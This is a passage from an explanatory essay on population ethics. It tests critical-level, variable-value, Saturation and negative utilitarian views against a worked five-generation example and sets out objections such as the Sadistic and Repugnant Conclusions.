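At a critical level of 10, each member of generation 4 contributes 5 − 10, or −5, to the value of the history. Their early deaths would not make the world better, because the view subtracts 10 once for each person who ever lives, however long they live. If a member of generation 4 dies halfway through life with a lifetime welfare of 2, their contribution falls to −8. If all 80 billion die this way, the value of the history falls from 1,500 to 1,260 billion.

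The two cases also differ from the person's own point of view. Even if nobody gains by being created, as Blackorby and colleagues hold, someone who survives a dangerous illness does gain by living longer. More life benefits a person already alive if it raises their lifetime welfare, and harms them if it lowers it. A treatment that gives a member of generation 4 another ten good years is therefore an improvement under the total, average and critical-level views.

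The mistake is easy to make if one applies the critical level to periods of time. An official who checked every year whether each citizen was above that level would in effect subtract the 10 points each time, and could conclude that the less happy citizens should die.

On a critical-level view, a death can still improve a history by preventing the births of people whose lives would fall below the critical level. If generation 3 has no children, for whatever reason, the history is 400 billion better than if generation 4 had lived, before we subtract any losses to generation 3. But that is a reason to prevent generation 4 from being born, which contraception would do without shortening anyone's life.

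### The Sadistic Conclusion

If good lives below the critical level make a history worse, enough of them can make it worse than one bad life would. At a critical level of 10, seven people at welfare level 5 each subtract 5, for a total of 35, while one person at −20 subtracts 30. The view therefore implies that it is better to add the one person, whose life is full of suffering, than the seven, who are glad to be alive. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius gave the name "Sadistic Conclusion" to the claim that it can be better to add a few people with bad lives than many people with lives worth living.

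A higher critical level makes the problem worse. At a level of 25, the person at −20 subtracts 45 and three people at 5 subtract 60, so adding only three good lives counts as worse than adding the bad one. Even people at 20, the level of generation 3, fall below the critical level, and ten of them subtract 50. If c is above zero, we can always find such a case, because the bad life subtracts a fixed amount while the loss from good lives below c grows with their number.

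The average view has the same implication. Starting from generation 1, adding generation 2 lowers the average from 80 to 60. Adding one billion people at −100 lowers it only to 63.6. So on the average view, adding a billion people in terrible suffering is better than adding 20 billion with good lives.

Some economists define the Sadistic Conclusion as a comparison of whole populations. On that definition, the average view does not imply it, because a population of good lives always has a higher average than a population of bad ones. Critical-level views still do. With a critical level of 30, for example, one person at −30 is better than four people at 10, because the populations' values are −60 and −80, respectively.

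Blackorby and colleagues accept the Sadistic Conclusion to keep existence independence. They point out that, on a critical-level view, adding good lives is always better than adding the same number of bad ones. Adding the good lives is worse only when there are many more of them, and on this view adding so many is already a mistake. They also reply that the conclusion often makes no difference to which choice is best. If some available history has an average above the critical level, then so does the best history on the critical-level view.

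The closed world is a case of this kind, since stopping after generation 3 or generation 2 is possible and better than any of the sadistic options. But this reply is less convincing when every option involves adding people. Suppose a civilisation could not prevent the next generation and had to choose between seven people at 5 and one at −20. A critical-level view with c at 10 would favour the one at −20, because it counts lives at 5 as making the world worse even though the people living them have reason to welcome them. That seems a serious objection to counting such lives this way.

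### Where to put the level

The total view puts its cutoff where a life stops being good for the person who lives it, so a higher cutoff needs a different justification. Blackorby and colleagues distinguish how good a life is for the person living it from whether it is better that the person exists at all. A life at zero wellbeing is as good for the person as a life with no experiences, which is a comparison between two ways of existing. The level of wellbeing above which it is better that the person exists need not be zero. This allows a positive critical level but gives no reason to choose a particular one.

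A cutoff might be based on intuitions about which lives are worth creating. Many people would hesitate to have a child who would be constantly ill and have just enough pleasure to make life worth living. But they may be thinking of the strain on the parents, the chance that the life will turn out to be bad, or the healthier child they could have instead. None of these concerns applies to generation 4, because its welfare is certain, it takes nothing from others, and no happier generation could take its place. If people are still reluctant to create generation 4, that would support a cutoff above 5, but their intuitions are probably too imprecise to settle whether it should be 10 or 25.

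A second basis is an account of what a flourishing life requires, such as close relationships, some understanding of the world and the freedom to pursue one's own projects. This would give the critical level a meaning, but people can have each of these things to a greater or lesser degree, so somebody still has to decide how much is enough. The account also doesn't explain why a life that falls short makes the world worse. We may think a friendship that never becomes close is less valuable than one that does, without thinking it better if the two people had never met. And if a mouse can never meet a human standard of flourishing, then applying the same critical level to all species implies that the existence of happy mice makes the world worse.

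Philosophers can also choose a critical level that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but any positive level does that, even 0.01. Greaves points out that critical-level views still imply a weaker version, on which for any population, some larger population of lives barely above the critical level is better. If the critical level c is 10, ten billion people at 80 have a total value of 700 billion, so more than 700 billion people at 11 would be better. If c is 25, more than 550 billion people at 26 would be better. One could therefore set c at the lowest level where this result no longer seems repugnant.

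This gives a procedure for choosing c, but raising c makes the Sadistic Conclusion worse, as Greaves also notes. Sakamoto (2024), in *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions*, describes another problem with high critical levels. If c is 25, a single person at 25 is better than any number of people at 24.9, because the one person contributes 0 and each of the others subtracts 0.1. This is a problem because lives at 24.9 are good. When c is 0, the corresponding result is that one neutral life is better than many slightly bad ones, which is uncontroversial.

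The objection that any particular level is arbitrary therefore has some force, though it is easy to overstate. On a critical-level view, a life just below the level subtracts only a little from the total. Generation 4 would subtract 8 billion if c were 5.1 and add 8 billion if c were 4.9, so a small error in the level would make little difference. Larger errors matter more. If the right level is 0 and a civilisation uses 25, it stops two generations early and loses 1,200 billion points of welfare.

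Totalists also face part of this problem, because they have to locate zero. A critical-level view with c at 6 ranks every pair of histories as the total view would if the true zero were 6 points higher. Two people could therefore agree on when every civilisation should end, while one says that lives at 5 are good but not worth creating and the other says that they are bad. Whether the totalist is right depends on whether such a life is good for the person living it. The critical-level theorist has to explain why a life can be good for the person living it and still not be worth adding, and none of the three bases above determines how good a life must be before it is worth adding.

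### A range of levels

In 1992, John Broome objected that critical-level utilitarianism needs a single critical level, which is hard to identify and justify. In *Weighing Lives*, he described an intuition that adding a person is very often ethically neutral, and added, "We do not think that just a single level of wellbeing is neutral." Blackorby and Donaldson answered him by replacing the critical level with a range, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) recount in *The structure of critical sets*. On their view, one history is better than another with a different population size only if it is better at every critical level in the range. If the ranking differs between levels, the two histories are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

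Suppose the range runs from 0 to 25. Adding generation 2, at 50, makes the history better at every level in the range, and adding generation 5, at −1, makes it worse at every level. Generations 3 and 4 fall within the range, so adding either makes the history neither better nor worse. The civilisation should therefore continue at least through generation 2 and stop before generation 5, but the ranking leaves open whether it should stop after generation 2, 3 or 4.

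This range avoids both troubling conclusions. A huge population at 1 is not better than ten billion people at 80, because it is worse at a critical level of 25. Adding one person at −20 is not better than adding seven people at 5, because adding the seven is better at a critical level of 0. But the view also doesn't imply that the ten billion excellent lives are better than the huge population, since they may be worse at a critical level of 0. Many people reject the Repugnant Conclusion because they are sure the excellent population is better, and a range that includes 0 does not support that judgment.

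Incomparability can also let a supposedly neutral generation cancel the badness of the one after it. Compared with stopping after generation 3, continuing through generation 5 adds 80 billion lives that are supposed to be neutral and 160 billion that are bad, so it ought to be worse. But the two generations add 240 billion units of value at a critical level of 0 and subtract 5,760 billion at a level of 25. Because the change is positive at one level and negative at the other, the longer history is not worse.

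In their paper on thresholds, Bossert and colleagues propose another kind of incomplete ranking, which keeps a single critical level but counts one history as better than another of a different size only if its value is higher by some minimum margin. In one version, the margin is the same however much the sizes differ. With a critical level of 10 and a margin of 500 billion, the histories ending after generations 2, 3 and 4 have values of 1,500, 1,900 and 1,500 billion, so none is better than another. All three are better than stopping after generation 1 or continuing through generation 5, and the neutral generation no longer offsets the bad one. However, a constant margin does not prevent the Sadistic Conclusion in larger cases. With enough people at 5, the loss they cause exceeds the loss from one person at −20 by more than any fixed margin.

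A range is less arbitrary than a single number, but the choice of its two ends still affects the answer. With a range from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 25, generation 3 becomes a clear improvement. A defender can argue that the lower end belongs at zero, because bad lives should never count as neutral, but the upper end raises the same questions as a single critical level. In *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology*, Thornley objects to both kinds of view and argues that critical levels cannot avoid certain repugnant and sadistic conclusions.

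### Avoiding both conclusions with a complete ranking

Some economists have looked for a view that avoids both conclusions and still ranks every pair of histories. In a 2001 paper, Blackorby and colleagues proposed a restricted version of critical-level utilitarianism, which sorts histories into three tiers by average welfare. Histories with an average above the critical level rank highest, and the view compares them with each other using the ordinary critical-level formula. Histories with a positive average at or below that level rank second, and it compares them by their averages. Histories with an average of zero or less rank last, and it compares them by total welfare. Any history with a positive average therefore ranks above any history with a negative one, so a population of bad lives can never outrank a population of good ones.

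The restriction violates existence independence. In the family example, with a critical level of 2, having one child is better if Euclid had an excellent life, but having two is better if he had a terrible one. Blackorby and colleagues preferred to keep independence and accept the Sadistic Conclusion. The restriction does not change when growth should stop in the closed world, where critical levels of 10 and 25 give the same best histories with or without it.

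Sakamoto shows that a complete ranking can avoid both conclusions, in the version that concerns additions to an existing population, while meeting several standard conditions. These include treating everyone impartially, counting it as better when someone gains and nobody loses, and never counting a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one as a loss. His formula adds two parts:

V = f(g(w₁) + … + g(wₙ)) + the geometric mean of welfare

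The function g turns each person's welfare into a score and can give priority to the worse off. The function f rises with the sum of the scores but never passes a fixed ceiling. Adding people with barely good lives therefore cannot raise the value without limit, which blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. The geometric mean is the nth root of all n welfare levels multiplied together, and it counts as 0 if anyone's welfare is at or below zero. Adding a bad life reduces the geometric mean to 0 and lowers f, so it can't be better than adding good lives.

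The drawback is clear if f has a ceiling of 1 and a value of 0 when the sum is 0. Ten billion people at 80 then have a value of about 81, nearly all of it from the geometric mean. Adding one person with a neutral life, at exactly 0, lowers the geometric mean to 0 and the value to at most 1, so a history containing a single person at 2 would be better. Making everyone else happier does not help, because the geometric mean stays at 0 and f can't exceed 1. Sakamoto describes a galactic utopia of trillions that one such life could ruin, and he considers this result unacceptable.

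He also gives a second formula that removes this problem for neutral lives but not for bad ones. It ranks histories first by how much their bad lives subtract, and considers good lives only to break a tie. One slightly bad life therefore makes any history worse, however much everyone else gains. In a civilisation of billions, at least a few people will have bad lives through misfortune, and under either formula the ranking would depend almost entirely on those few lives. These proposals avoid both conclusions, but their own implications seem at least as bad as accepting one of them, and the impossibility theorems explain why a better compromise is so hard to find.

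### A maximum number of people

People worried about overpopulation often propose a limit on numbers instead of a standard for welfare. A limit of 70 billion people who ever live would stop the closed world after generation 3, as a critical level of 10 does. The results match only because of the figures in the table. If better technology raised generation 4's welfare from 5 to 15, the critical level would allow that generation, but the limit would still exclude it.

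If a fixed number of people mattered for its own sake, whether we should create more people could depend on how many lived long ago. Blackorby and colleagues discuss views on which the critical level depends on population size, such as one that sets it at 0 for up to three people and 9 for a larger population. Applied to the parent deciding whether to have a second child, with Euclid as the only other person, this view favours two children. If we then discover that Euclid had an identical twin with the same welfare, it favours one. A limit on numbers has the same defect. If archaeologists found that a billion more people had lived in ancient times than anyone had thought, a limit of 70 billion would require a billion fewer people in the future, although the discovery changed nothing for anyone who might be born.

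Blackorby and colleagues doubt that anyone could choose such numbers without looking at how many people the solar system or the universe can support. If we choose them that way, "value becomes confounded with constraints", because the definition of what is good then depends on the resources available. Resources matter because crowding and scarcity make lives worse, and the welfare figures already include that effect. The same is true of most other reasons for a limit, such as preventing conflict or keeping a society governable. Protecting wilderness for its own sake would be a reason beyond human welfare, but the objection there is to the damage people do, and a larger population that did less damage would be better on that score.

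A population limit can still be a sensible policy. Governments can count people more easily than they can measure lifetime welfare, and a limit may be the best way to prevent a fall in living standards. It should change when technology or resources change.

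## Views on which each extra life adds less

Ten billion extra people with good lives may seem a great gain if only ten billion others ever live, but a small gain if 300 billion others do. Hurka (1983), in *Value and population size*, set out principles that capture this judgement, which he thought many people share. Philosophers call the resulting views variable-value views, and they are a compromise between the total view and the average view. According to the textbook chapter *Population Ethics*, they approximate the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones.

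### A ceiling on the value of numbers

Tarsney and Thomas (2022), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the simplest variable-value view as a formula:

V = average welfare × g(N)

Here N is the number of people who ever live. The function g rises with N by smaller and smaller steps and never passes a fixed ceiling. Ng (1989), in *What Should We Do About Future Generations?*, discussed a view of this form under the name Theory X′. He did not recommend it for impartial comparisons, because he found the case for the Repugnant Conclusion compelling and preferred the total view.

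For the closed world, suppose that g(N) is N/(N + 50), with N in billions.

| Last generation | People who have ever lived (billions) | Average welfare | N/(N + 50) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80 | 0.17 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 0.38 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 70 | 37.1 | 0.58 | 21.7 |
| 4 | 150 | 20 | 0.75 | 15.0 |
| 5 | 310 | 9.2 | 0.86 | 7.9 |

On this version, growth should stop after generation 2. Average welfare times N is total welfare, so the value equals total welfare divided by N + 50. A new life therefore improves the history exactly when its welfare is above the history's current value. In an empty world that value is 0, so any good life is an improvement, as on the total view. After generation 1 the value is 13.3, and generation 2's welfare of 50 is well above it. After generation 2 the value is 22.5, and generation 3's welfare of 20 is just below it.

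The number 50 sets how quickly extra people lose their importance, and changing it can change when growth should stop. With any number below 6, growth should stop after generation 1, as on the average view. Between 6 and 60 it should stop after generation 2, between 60 and 450 after generation 3, and above 450 after generation 4, as on the total view. The idea that numbers matter less when there are many people doesn't specify how many people count as many, so it can support stopping after any of these generations.

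Like the average view, this one avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, because adding people can never raise a population's value above its average welfare. It still allows a milder trade-off, in which more than 1,000 billion people with an average welfare of 14 would be better than ten billion with an average of 80, whose value is 13.3.

The view also shares the worst features of averaging. Suppose that after generation 2 we could add either the 40 billion people of generation 3, at 20, or one billion people at −20. Adding generation 3 lowers the value to 21.7, while adding the billion bad lives lowers it only to 22.0, so on this view adding the bad lives is better, which is the Sadistic Conclusion again. *The diminishing marginal value of happy people*, a reply to Hurka, argues that his compromise is no improvement on the total and average views. In cases like this one, the criticism seems right.

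As on the average view, people who died long ago affect the answer. Suppose historians learn that 100 billion people lived neutral lives, at exactly 0, before generation 1. The total stays the same but N rises by 100 billion, which moves the best place to stop from generation 2 to generation 3. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* calls this kind of problem "Egyptology".

### Counting kinds of lives

Variable-value views discount every new life equally once the population is large. Forethought's April 2026 draft *The Saturation View* proposes a discount that depends on how closely a life resembles others. The philosopher William MacAskill developed the proposal with Christian Tarsney.

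MacAskill begins by comparing two futures. In one, a vast number of people lead excellent and very different lives. The other contains the same number of exact copies of the best-off person in the first. He thinks the varied future is better, but it can't be if only welfare levels matter. Raising everyone in the varied future to the level of its best-off member would improve it, because this would be better for some and worse for nobody. The improved future would have exactly the same welfare levels as the future of copies, so the two would be equally good if only welfare levels matter. The future of copies would therefore be better than the original varied one. To reject this argument, one has to hold that something besides welfare levels makes a future good.

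He defends the value of variety by considering a single, extremely long life. Most people would prefer a range of wonderful experiences to the single best one repeated forever, even if they were guaranteed never to be bored. If variety matters within a life, he argues, it may also matter across lives. One commenter on the forum post *The Saturation View* replied that people can't really imagine a life without boredom. On the commenter's account, variety is good because people enjoy it, and the welfare figures already include that enjoyment.

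A sharper objection is that variety across lives may benefit nobody. *The Reified Referent*, a later critique, imagines two people in sealed rooms who never learn of each other. In one world, the first person gets a foot massage and the second a wonderful meal. In the other, both get the meal. Each person is equally well off in both worlds, yet on MacAskill's view the first world is better. Elliott Thornley similarly objected that moving from copies to variety makes some people worse off and nobody better off. In his replies to comments on *The Saturation View*, MacAskill answers that his view makes a claim about the pattern of value in the world, and that anyone who thinks art or wilderness is valuable in itself makes the same kind of claim. His answer shows that the view is coherent, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that only what happens to people matters.

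### How the Saturation View works

The view requires a map of types, which are qualitative kinds of experience or of life, with similar types close together. An experience's type does not include how good it is. Each good experience adds intensity to its own place on the map and to places nearby, in proportion to its welfare. A concave function then converts intensity into illumination, so each extra unit of intensity adds less illumination than the one before, and the function never passes a fixed ceiling. Bad experiences add negative intensity, which the function converts separately. The value of a world is the total illumination from good experiences across the map minus the total from bad ones. MacAskill compares the map to a colour wheel under many small lamps, where each good experience puts current into the lamps above it.

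He illustrates this with a toy version in which the map is a three-by-three grid. The central cell is for nearly neutral lives, with a welfare between −0.01 and 0.01, which illuminate only that cell. The other eight cells are for types of life further from neutral. Each of these lives divides its intensity equally among its own cell and the cells that touch it, including diagonally. An intensity of x gives an illumination of x/(x + 1).

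Suppose everyone lives the same type of life, in the middle of one side of the grid, which reaches six cells. With a total welfare of 6, each of those cells has an intensity of 1 and an illumination of 0.5, so the world has a value of 3. A total of 12 raises the value only to 4, and a total of 600 raises it to 5.94. A world of identical lives can never reach 6. If the same total of 600 is spread equally over all eight types, the value is about 8.85, and a varied world can come as close to 9 as we like.

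In the full theory, the map would have at least trillions of trillions of cells, and each life would light only a tiny part of it. MacAskill also prefers a function that stays almost linear until very many similar lives exist. Two identical blissful lives would then be nearly twice as good as one, and in ordinary circumstances the view would give almost the same answers as the total view.

### Escaping the mere addition paradox

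On the Saturation View, the first step of the mere addition paradox is still an improvement, because more good lives always add some value. MacAskill avoids the paradox by restricting the levelling premise to cases where the types of life stay the same.

In the toy version, a world with enormous numbers of people at welfare level 10 in each of the eight outer types has a value very close to 9. Making everyone slightly better off and adding 10^100 people at welfare level 0.001 improves this world a little. Reaching the Repugnant Conclusion would require replacing its population with an equally varied one made up only of lives barely worth living. No such population is possible, because lives that close to neutral all belong in the central cell. A world of such people has a value below 1, however many there are.

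The argument depends on what MacAskill calls low-welfare confinement. This is the assumption that the best possible world of barely good lives is worse than the best possible world of better lives, because barely good lives can cover only a limited part of the map. Without it, a large enough variety of barely good lives could fill the map, and the Repugnant Conclusion would return.

One of MacAskill's two defences is that certain experiences, such as creative insight or awe, never occur in a barely good form, so barely good experiences are less varied. This is plausible for single experiences but much less so for whole lives. A life could contain every kind of joy, and enough suffering to cancel nearly all of it, and so be barely worth living. MacAskill leans towards applying the view to experiences. He accepts that a huge population with such "rollercoaster" lives could then be better than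 a smaller one with excellent lives, and he does not find this repugnant.

His other defence is that we should draw the map to fit our considered moral judgements, including that the Repugnant Conclusion is repugnant. He writes that we can treat types and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want". A forum commenter calls low-welfare confinement ad hoc, since barely good lives might just as well be more varied than excellent ones. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes the broader complaint that a theorist who fits the map to his own intuitions will get the results he wants from the function. Fitting a theory to moral judgements is common in philosophy and isn't a mistake in itself. But if the map is drawn to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, avoiding it is no extra evidence for the view.

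The view gives little support for ending a civilisation while its people still have good lives. If we apply it to whole lives, each of the first four generations of the closed world adds some value and the fifth subtracts some, so growth should stop after generation 4, as on the total view. The two views differ on how much generation 4 adds. If its members live much as earlier people did, its 80 billion lives may add very little, and even a small sacrifice by earlier generations to make those lives possible might not be justified.

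If the view is applied to experiences, it can imply that stopping earlier is better. Suppose each life in generation 4 contains joys worth 10 and suffering worth 5. If billions of people have already felt joys of that kind but the suffering is of a new kind, the suffering could lower the world's value by more than the joys raise it. Generation 4 would then make the history worse, even though each of its members has a life worth living.

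### When suffering is saturated

If illumination has a ceiling for bad lives as well as good ones, further suffering can eventually make almost no difference to the value of the world. In the toy version, suppose that 750 people have already lived in torment at −80, all with the same type of life, reaching six cells. Together, their lives give each of those cells a negative intensity of 10,000. One more such life lowers the value of the world by less than a millionth of a point, compared with about 5.6 in an empty world. Any number of further such lives could lower the value by no more than 0.0006 in total. But adding one person at 0.005 in the central cell raises the value by almost 0.005 if no good life has yet lit that cell. It would therefore be better to add that person and a billion more people in torment than to add nobody.

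Killing can make almost as little difference to the value of the world. Suppose the 750 people have happy lives on course for a welfare of 80, and someone kills them all halfway through, so that each ends with 40. The value of the world falls by only 0.0006. If their deaths made room for one person with a very different type of life and a welfare of just 0.01, the gain could be about 0.005, and the toy version would rank the outcome with the killings higher. On the total view, the killings would remove 30,000 points of welfare and the new person would add only 0.01. A person who accepts constraints could still say that the killing is wrong, but the ranking would hardly reflect what the victims lost.

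Forethought's draft calls the problem "cheap suffering", and MacAskill considers the handling of very bad worlds the strongest argument against his view. He has considered leaving suffering uncapped, so that each bad life always counts in full. But then a minuscule chance of vast enough suffering would outweigh a near-certain utopia, and he wants to avoid such gambles. He also argues that any view with a limit on how bad a world can be has a similar problem if it is combined with maximising expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or to contain enormous suffering already, and someone can act in a way that creates one barely good life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If the limit is low enough and the existing suffering has almost reached it, the trillion lives add so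 little badness that the act has positive expected value.

This shows that rival views with a limit share the problem, but it doesn't make the result easier to accept. Cosmos Institute concludes that capping suffering and leaving it uncapped both fail. MacAskill's remaining reply is that if the limit is very distant, extra suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies, and our intuitions about such cases may be unreliable. A forum commenter points out that the Repugnant Conclusion also involves astronomical numbers. If intuitions about such cases are too unreliable to count against the Saturation View, they are hardly a strong reason to prefer it to the total view.

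The problem is especially serious for a civilisation in decline. On these views, the more people have already suffered from hunger and crowding, the weaker the reason to spare another generation the same suffering.

### A vast population nobody can affect

Tarsney and Thomas show that the average view and variable-value views can give more weight to the size of a large future once we include the background population, meaning the people and animals whose existence and welfare do not depend on our choice. As the background population grows, these views come to rank our options as a critical-level view would, with the critical level at the background population's average welfare. When the background population is left out, these views give little weight to the size of a large future, which is why they are often thought to make humanity's survival less important than additive views do.

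The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose that M people live elsewhere, with an average welfare of 20, and we add n people at welfare w. The overall average becomes:

20 + n(w − 20) / (M + n)

If M is vast compared with n, M + n is almost the same whatever we do, so the option with the highest average is the one with the highest n(w − 20). This is the formula for a critical level of 20. The table adds a background of one million billion people at 20 to the closed world.

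| Last generation | Average without the background | Average with the background | Value at critical level 20 (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20.00060 | 600 |
| 2 | 60 | 20.00120 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 37.1 | 20.00120 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 20 | 20.00000 | 0 |
| 5 | 9.2 | 19.99664 | −3,360 |

Without the background population, the average view favours stopping after generation 1. With it, generation 2 is a clear improvement, and generation 3, whose welfare is exactly 20, makes almost no difference. Generations 4 and 5 make things worse in proportion to their numbers. A much smaller background population would also change the answer, since just over ten billion people at welfare 20 would be enough for generation 2 to raise the overall average.

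Tarsney and Thomas estimate how much this could affect the importance of survival. They assume a present generation of 10 billion people and a possible future population of 100 million billion, with an even chance that it will exist. Future people would have a welfare of 2. The present generation could have 1.5, or accept 1 to make survival more likely. With no background population, the sacrifice is worthwhile on the average view only if it raises the chance of survival by at least 25 percentage points. With a background population of 10^13 individuals with an average welfare of 0, an increase of about 1 in 8,000 is enough. With 10^20, the figure is about 1 in 40 million, almost the same as on the total view.

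These background populations are plausible. About 100 billion humans have ever lived, but other animals far outnumber them. If 100 billion mammals have been alive at any given time since the dinosaurs died out, and one in ten died and was replaced each year, more than 6 × 10^17 mammals have lived. Tarsney and Thomas weight each mammal by its lifespan and the number of neurons in its cortex, so that it counts for much less than a human, and round the total down to 10^13. The larger figure is speculative because it assumes a thousand civilisations elsewhere, each as large as ours might become.

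A defender of the average view might reply that we should ignore everyone we can't affect. Tarsney and Thomas answer that this abandons the aim of making the world as a whole better, and that it can put people with the same values in conflict. Suppose Ann must create either one person at 0, who will die before Bob makes his choice, or one person at −1, who will still be alive. Bob must then create either three people at 5 or one at 6. Each averages only over people alive at or after the time of their own choice. If Ann creates the person at 0, Bob will create the one at 6, for an average of 3 from Ann's point of view. If she creates the person at −1, that life will count in Bob's average too, and he will create the three at 5 because they offset it more than one person at 6 would. The average will then be 3.5. Ann therefore creates the bad life, although both would have preferred the person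 at 0 followed by the three at 5.

The result makes numbers matter again, but large numbers count against survival if future lives would be worse than the background average. With a background at 20, continuing the closed world from generation 3 to generation 5 is a loss of 4,560 billion points, and more people at the same levels would make the loss larger. The verdict therefore depends on the background average, which nobody knows. Tarsney and Thomas suggest that if small, short-lived animals make up most of the background, the average is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. If it were exactly 0, the average view would favour continuing through generation 4. If it were −2, the view would also favour adding generation 5, because its 160 billion slightly bad lives would raise the average. If most of the background belongs to advanced civilisations elsewhere, the average could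 be almost anything.

On the Saturation View, each new life here counts for less if there are distant lives like ours in the background, while distant lives unlike ours make no difference. A reader of MacAskill's replies objects that in an infinite and sufficiently varied universe, every type of experience would already exist infinitely many times, so nothing anyone did could add value. The draft anticipates this problem, and MacAskill leans towards measuring intensity with an extended number system that includes infinitely small quantities. One more good life, or any other improvement, would then still make such a universe better, but even the survival of a whole civilisation would add no more than an infinitesimal amount of value.

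## Views that count in favour of an early end

A useful classification of views on human extinction separates going extinct, a process that people live through, from being extinct, a state with nobody left in it. Nearly everyone agrees that going extinct is bad if it brings suffering or cuts lives short. On equivalence views, nothing else about extinction is bad, so humanity could end without any loss if everyone freely chose to have no children and nobody suffered from the choice. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad, because the world then lacks the happiness, art or knowledge that later people would have had. On pro-extinction views, being extinct is better than carrying on, although most people who hold such views condemn killing as a way to bring it about.

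The total view is a further-loss view when the future would be good and a pro-extinction view when it would be bad. In the closed world, it changes from the first to the second after generation 4. Other views favour stopping much sooner, or at least imply that there is nothing wrong with it, because they give more weight to suffering than to happiness or no weight to the happiness of people who would otherwise never exist.

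### Negative utilitarianism

Negative utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that leaves the least suffering. On this view, one history is better than another if it contains less suffering, however much happiness either contains. The usual source is Karl Popper's remark that pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure, though Mogensen notes that Popper later disowned this reading.

Knutsson (2024) defends such a view, holding that the best possible population size is zero and that there is no such thing as positive welfare. He thinks philosophers had largely answered the main questions of population ethics by the 1990s, and he credits much of this to Clark Wolf and Christoph Fehige. Wolf ranked outcomes first by how much misery they contain and used other principles only to break ties. Fehige compared a person whose preferences are all satisfied to a full barrel, which cannot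 be made fuller but becomes less full if a single glass is taken out. On his view, creating a person and satisfying all their preferences achieves nothing of value, and one frustrated preference makes the result slightly bad. Knutsson traces similar ideas to the Epicureans, for whom pleasure was the absence of distress.

The barrel is a good picture of thirst, where drinking removes a lack. It is less convincing for someone who happens to hear a beautiful piece of music and was missing nothing beforehand. If some happiness is more than relief, a negative utilitarian needs another reason why it can't make up for suffering. Wolf offers a moral reason. On his theory, it is wrong to give some people bliss when that means misery for others. But this reason only covers trade-offs between people, so it doesn't explain why one person's joys could not make up for their own pains.

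This matters for the closed world because lifetime welfare is happiness minus suffering. Suppose that each person in generation 1 has 90 units of happiness and 10 of suffering, for a lifetime welfare of 80, and each person in generation 4 has 35 of happiness and 30 of suffering, for a lifetime welfare of 5. Generation 1 then contains 100 billion units of suffering and generation 4 contains 2,400 billion. To a negative utilitarian, every generation with any suffering makes the history worse, and almost every life contains some. Growth should therefore stop after generation 1, and it would have been better if the civilisation had never begun. On a view that counts only lives that are bad on balance, each person's happiness first offsets their own suffering, and only the remaining badness counts. None remains in the first four generations, so this view gives no reason to stop before generation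 5, three generations later than on the negative utilitarian view.

Mogensen points out that negative utilitarianism doesn't clearly favour human extinction in particular. Other animals would go on suffering without us, so only ending all sentient life would minimise suffering. Few philosophers now defend the view, partly because of R. N. Smart's objection that it would favour painlessly killing everyone. But many accept part of the thought behind it, that we must respond to suffering in a way that we need not respond to a mere lack of pleasure.

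### Suffering that no happiness can outweigh

A more moderate position is that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering but not for the worst suffering. On this view, which Mogensen (2022) calls lexical threshold negative utilitarianism, some lives are so terrible that adding even one makes a history worse, no matter how many good lives come with it or how good they are. *The weight of suffering* shows how to derive the view from premises that many people find plausible, though Mogensen doesn't endorse it.

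The argument's first main premise is that some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living. Denying this normally means accepting the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion, that for ten billion people living long lives of agony, there is some larger population of slightly bad lives that is worse. The second main premise is that enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any population of good ones. The argument also assumes transitivity, completeness (of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other) and separability, also called existence independence, which supports critical-level views.

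For illustration, suppose that tortured lives have a welfare of −100 and slightly bad lives −1, and that ten billion tortured lives are worse than any number of slightly bad ones. The first step is to show that a single tortured life is also worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it weren't, it would be no worse than some number of them, say a million. By separability, we could then replace the ten billion tortured lives one at a time, each with a million slightly bad lives, without ever improving the outcome. The ten billion tortured lives would therefore be no worse than ten million billion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the premise.

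The second step starts with any population of excellent lives. The other main premise implies that some number of lives at −1, perhaps a trillion, would outweigh them, so adding both groups would make a history worse. One tortured life is worse than all those slightly bad lives combined, so adding it together with the excellent lives must also make the history worse.

Nobody in the closed world has a life anywhere near −100, so the conclusion gives no reason to stop there. But this is only because the example makes everyone in a generation equally well off. If one person in ten billion had a tortured life, generation 2 would contain two such people. The other 20 billion or so, each at 50, could not make up for them, so growth should stop after generation 1.

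Some readers take Ursula Le Guin's story of Omelas to support the view that one person's suffering can outweigh the happiness of many. The happiness of a whole city depends on keeping one child in filth and misery, and a few citizens walk away when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks they are refusing to take part in a wrong, since leaving doesn't help the child. He argues that one can condemn using a child in this way without holding any view about whether her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. He then imagines a child suffering in a far-off country for reasons unconnected with Omelas, where rescuing her would destroy the city. In this case, he no longer finds it obvious that her suffering outweighs the city's happiness. The philosopher Jamie Mayerfeld reports the opposite intuition about such cases.

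Resisting the conclusion requires giving up a premise. Mogensen cannot take abandoning transitivity seriously, and abandoning separability would again make our choices depend on the welfare of the long dead. Abandoning completeness is more plausible but helps little, because it blocks only the first step. The second still works with ten billion tortured lives in place of one. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10^28 expected future people, of whom ten billion would be one in every billion billion.

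That leaves the two main premises. The total view is incompatible with the first, because it treats generation 5, with its 160 billion people at −1, as exactly as bad as 1.6 billion people at −100. Someone who finds this too harsh might say that tortured lives and vast numbers of slightly bad ones are incomparable. Mogensen shows that even then, the other premises imply that wiping out all sentient life would not be worse than a blissful future with enough tortured lives in it.

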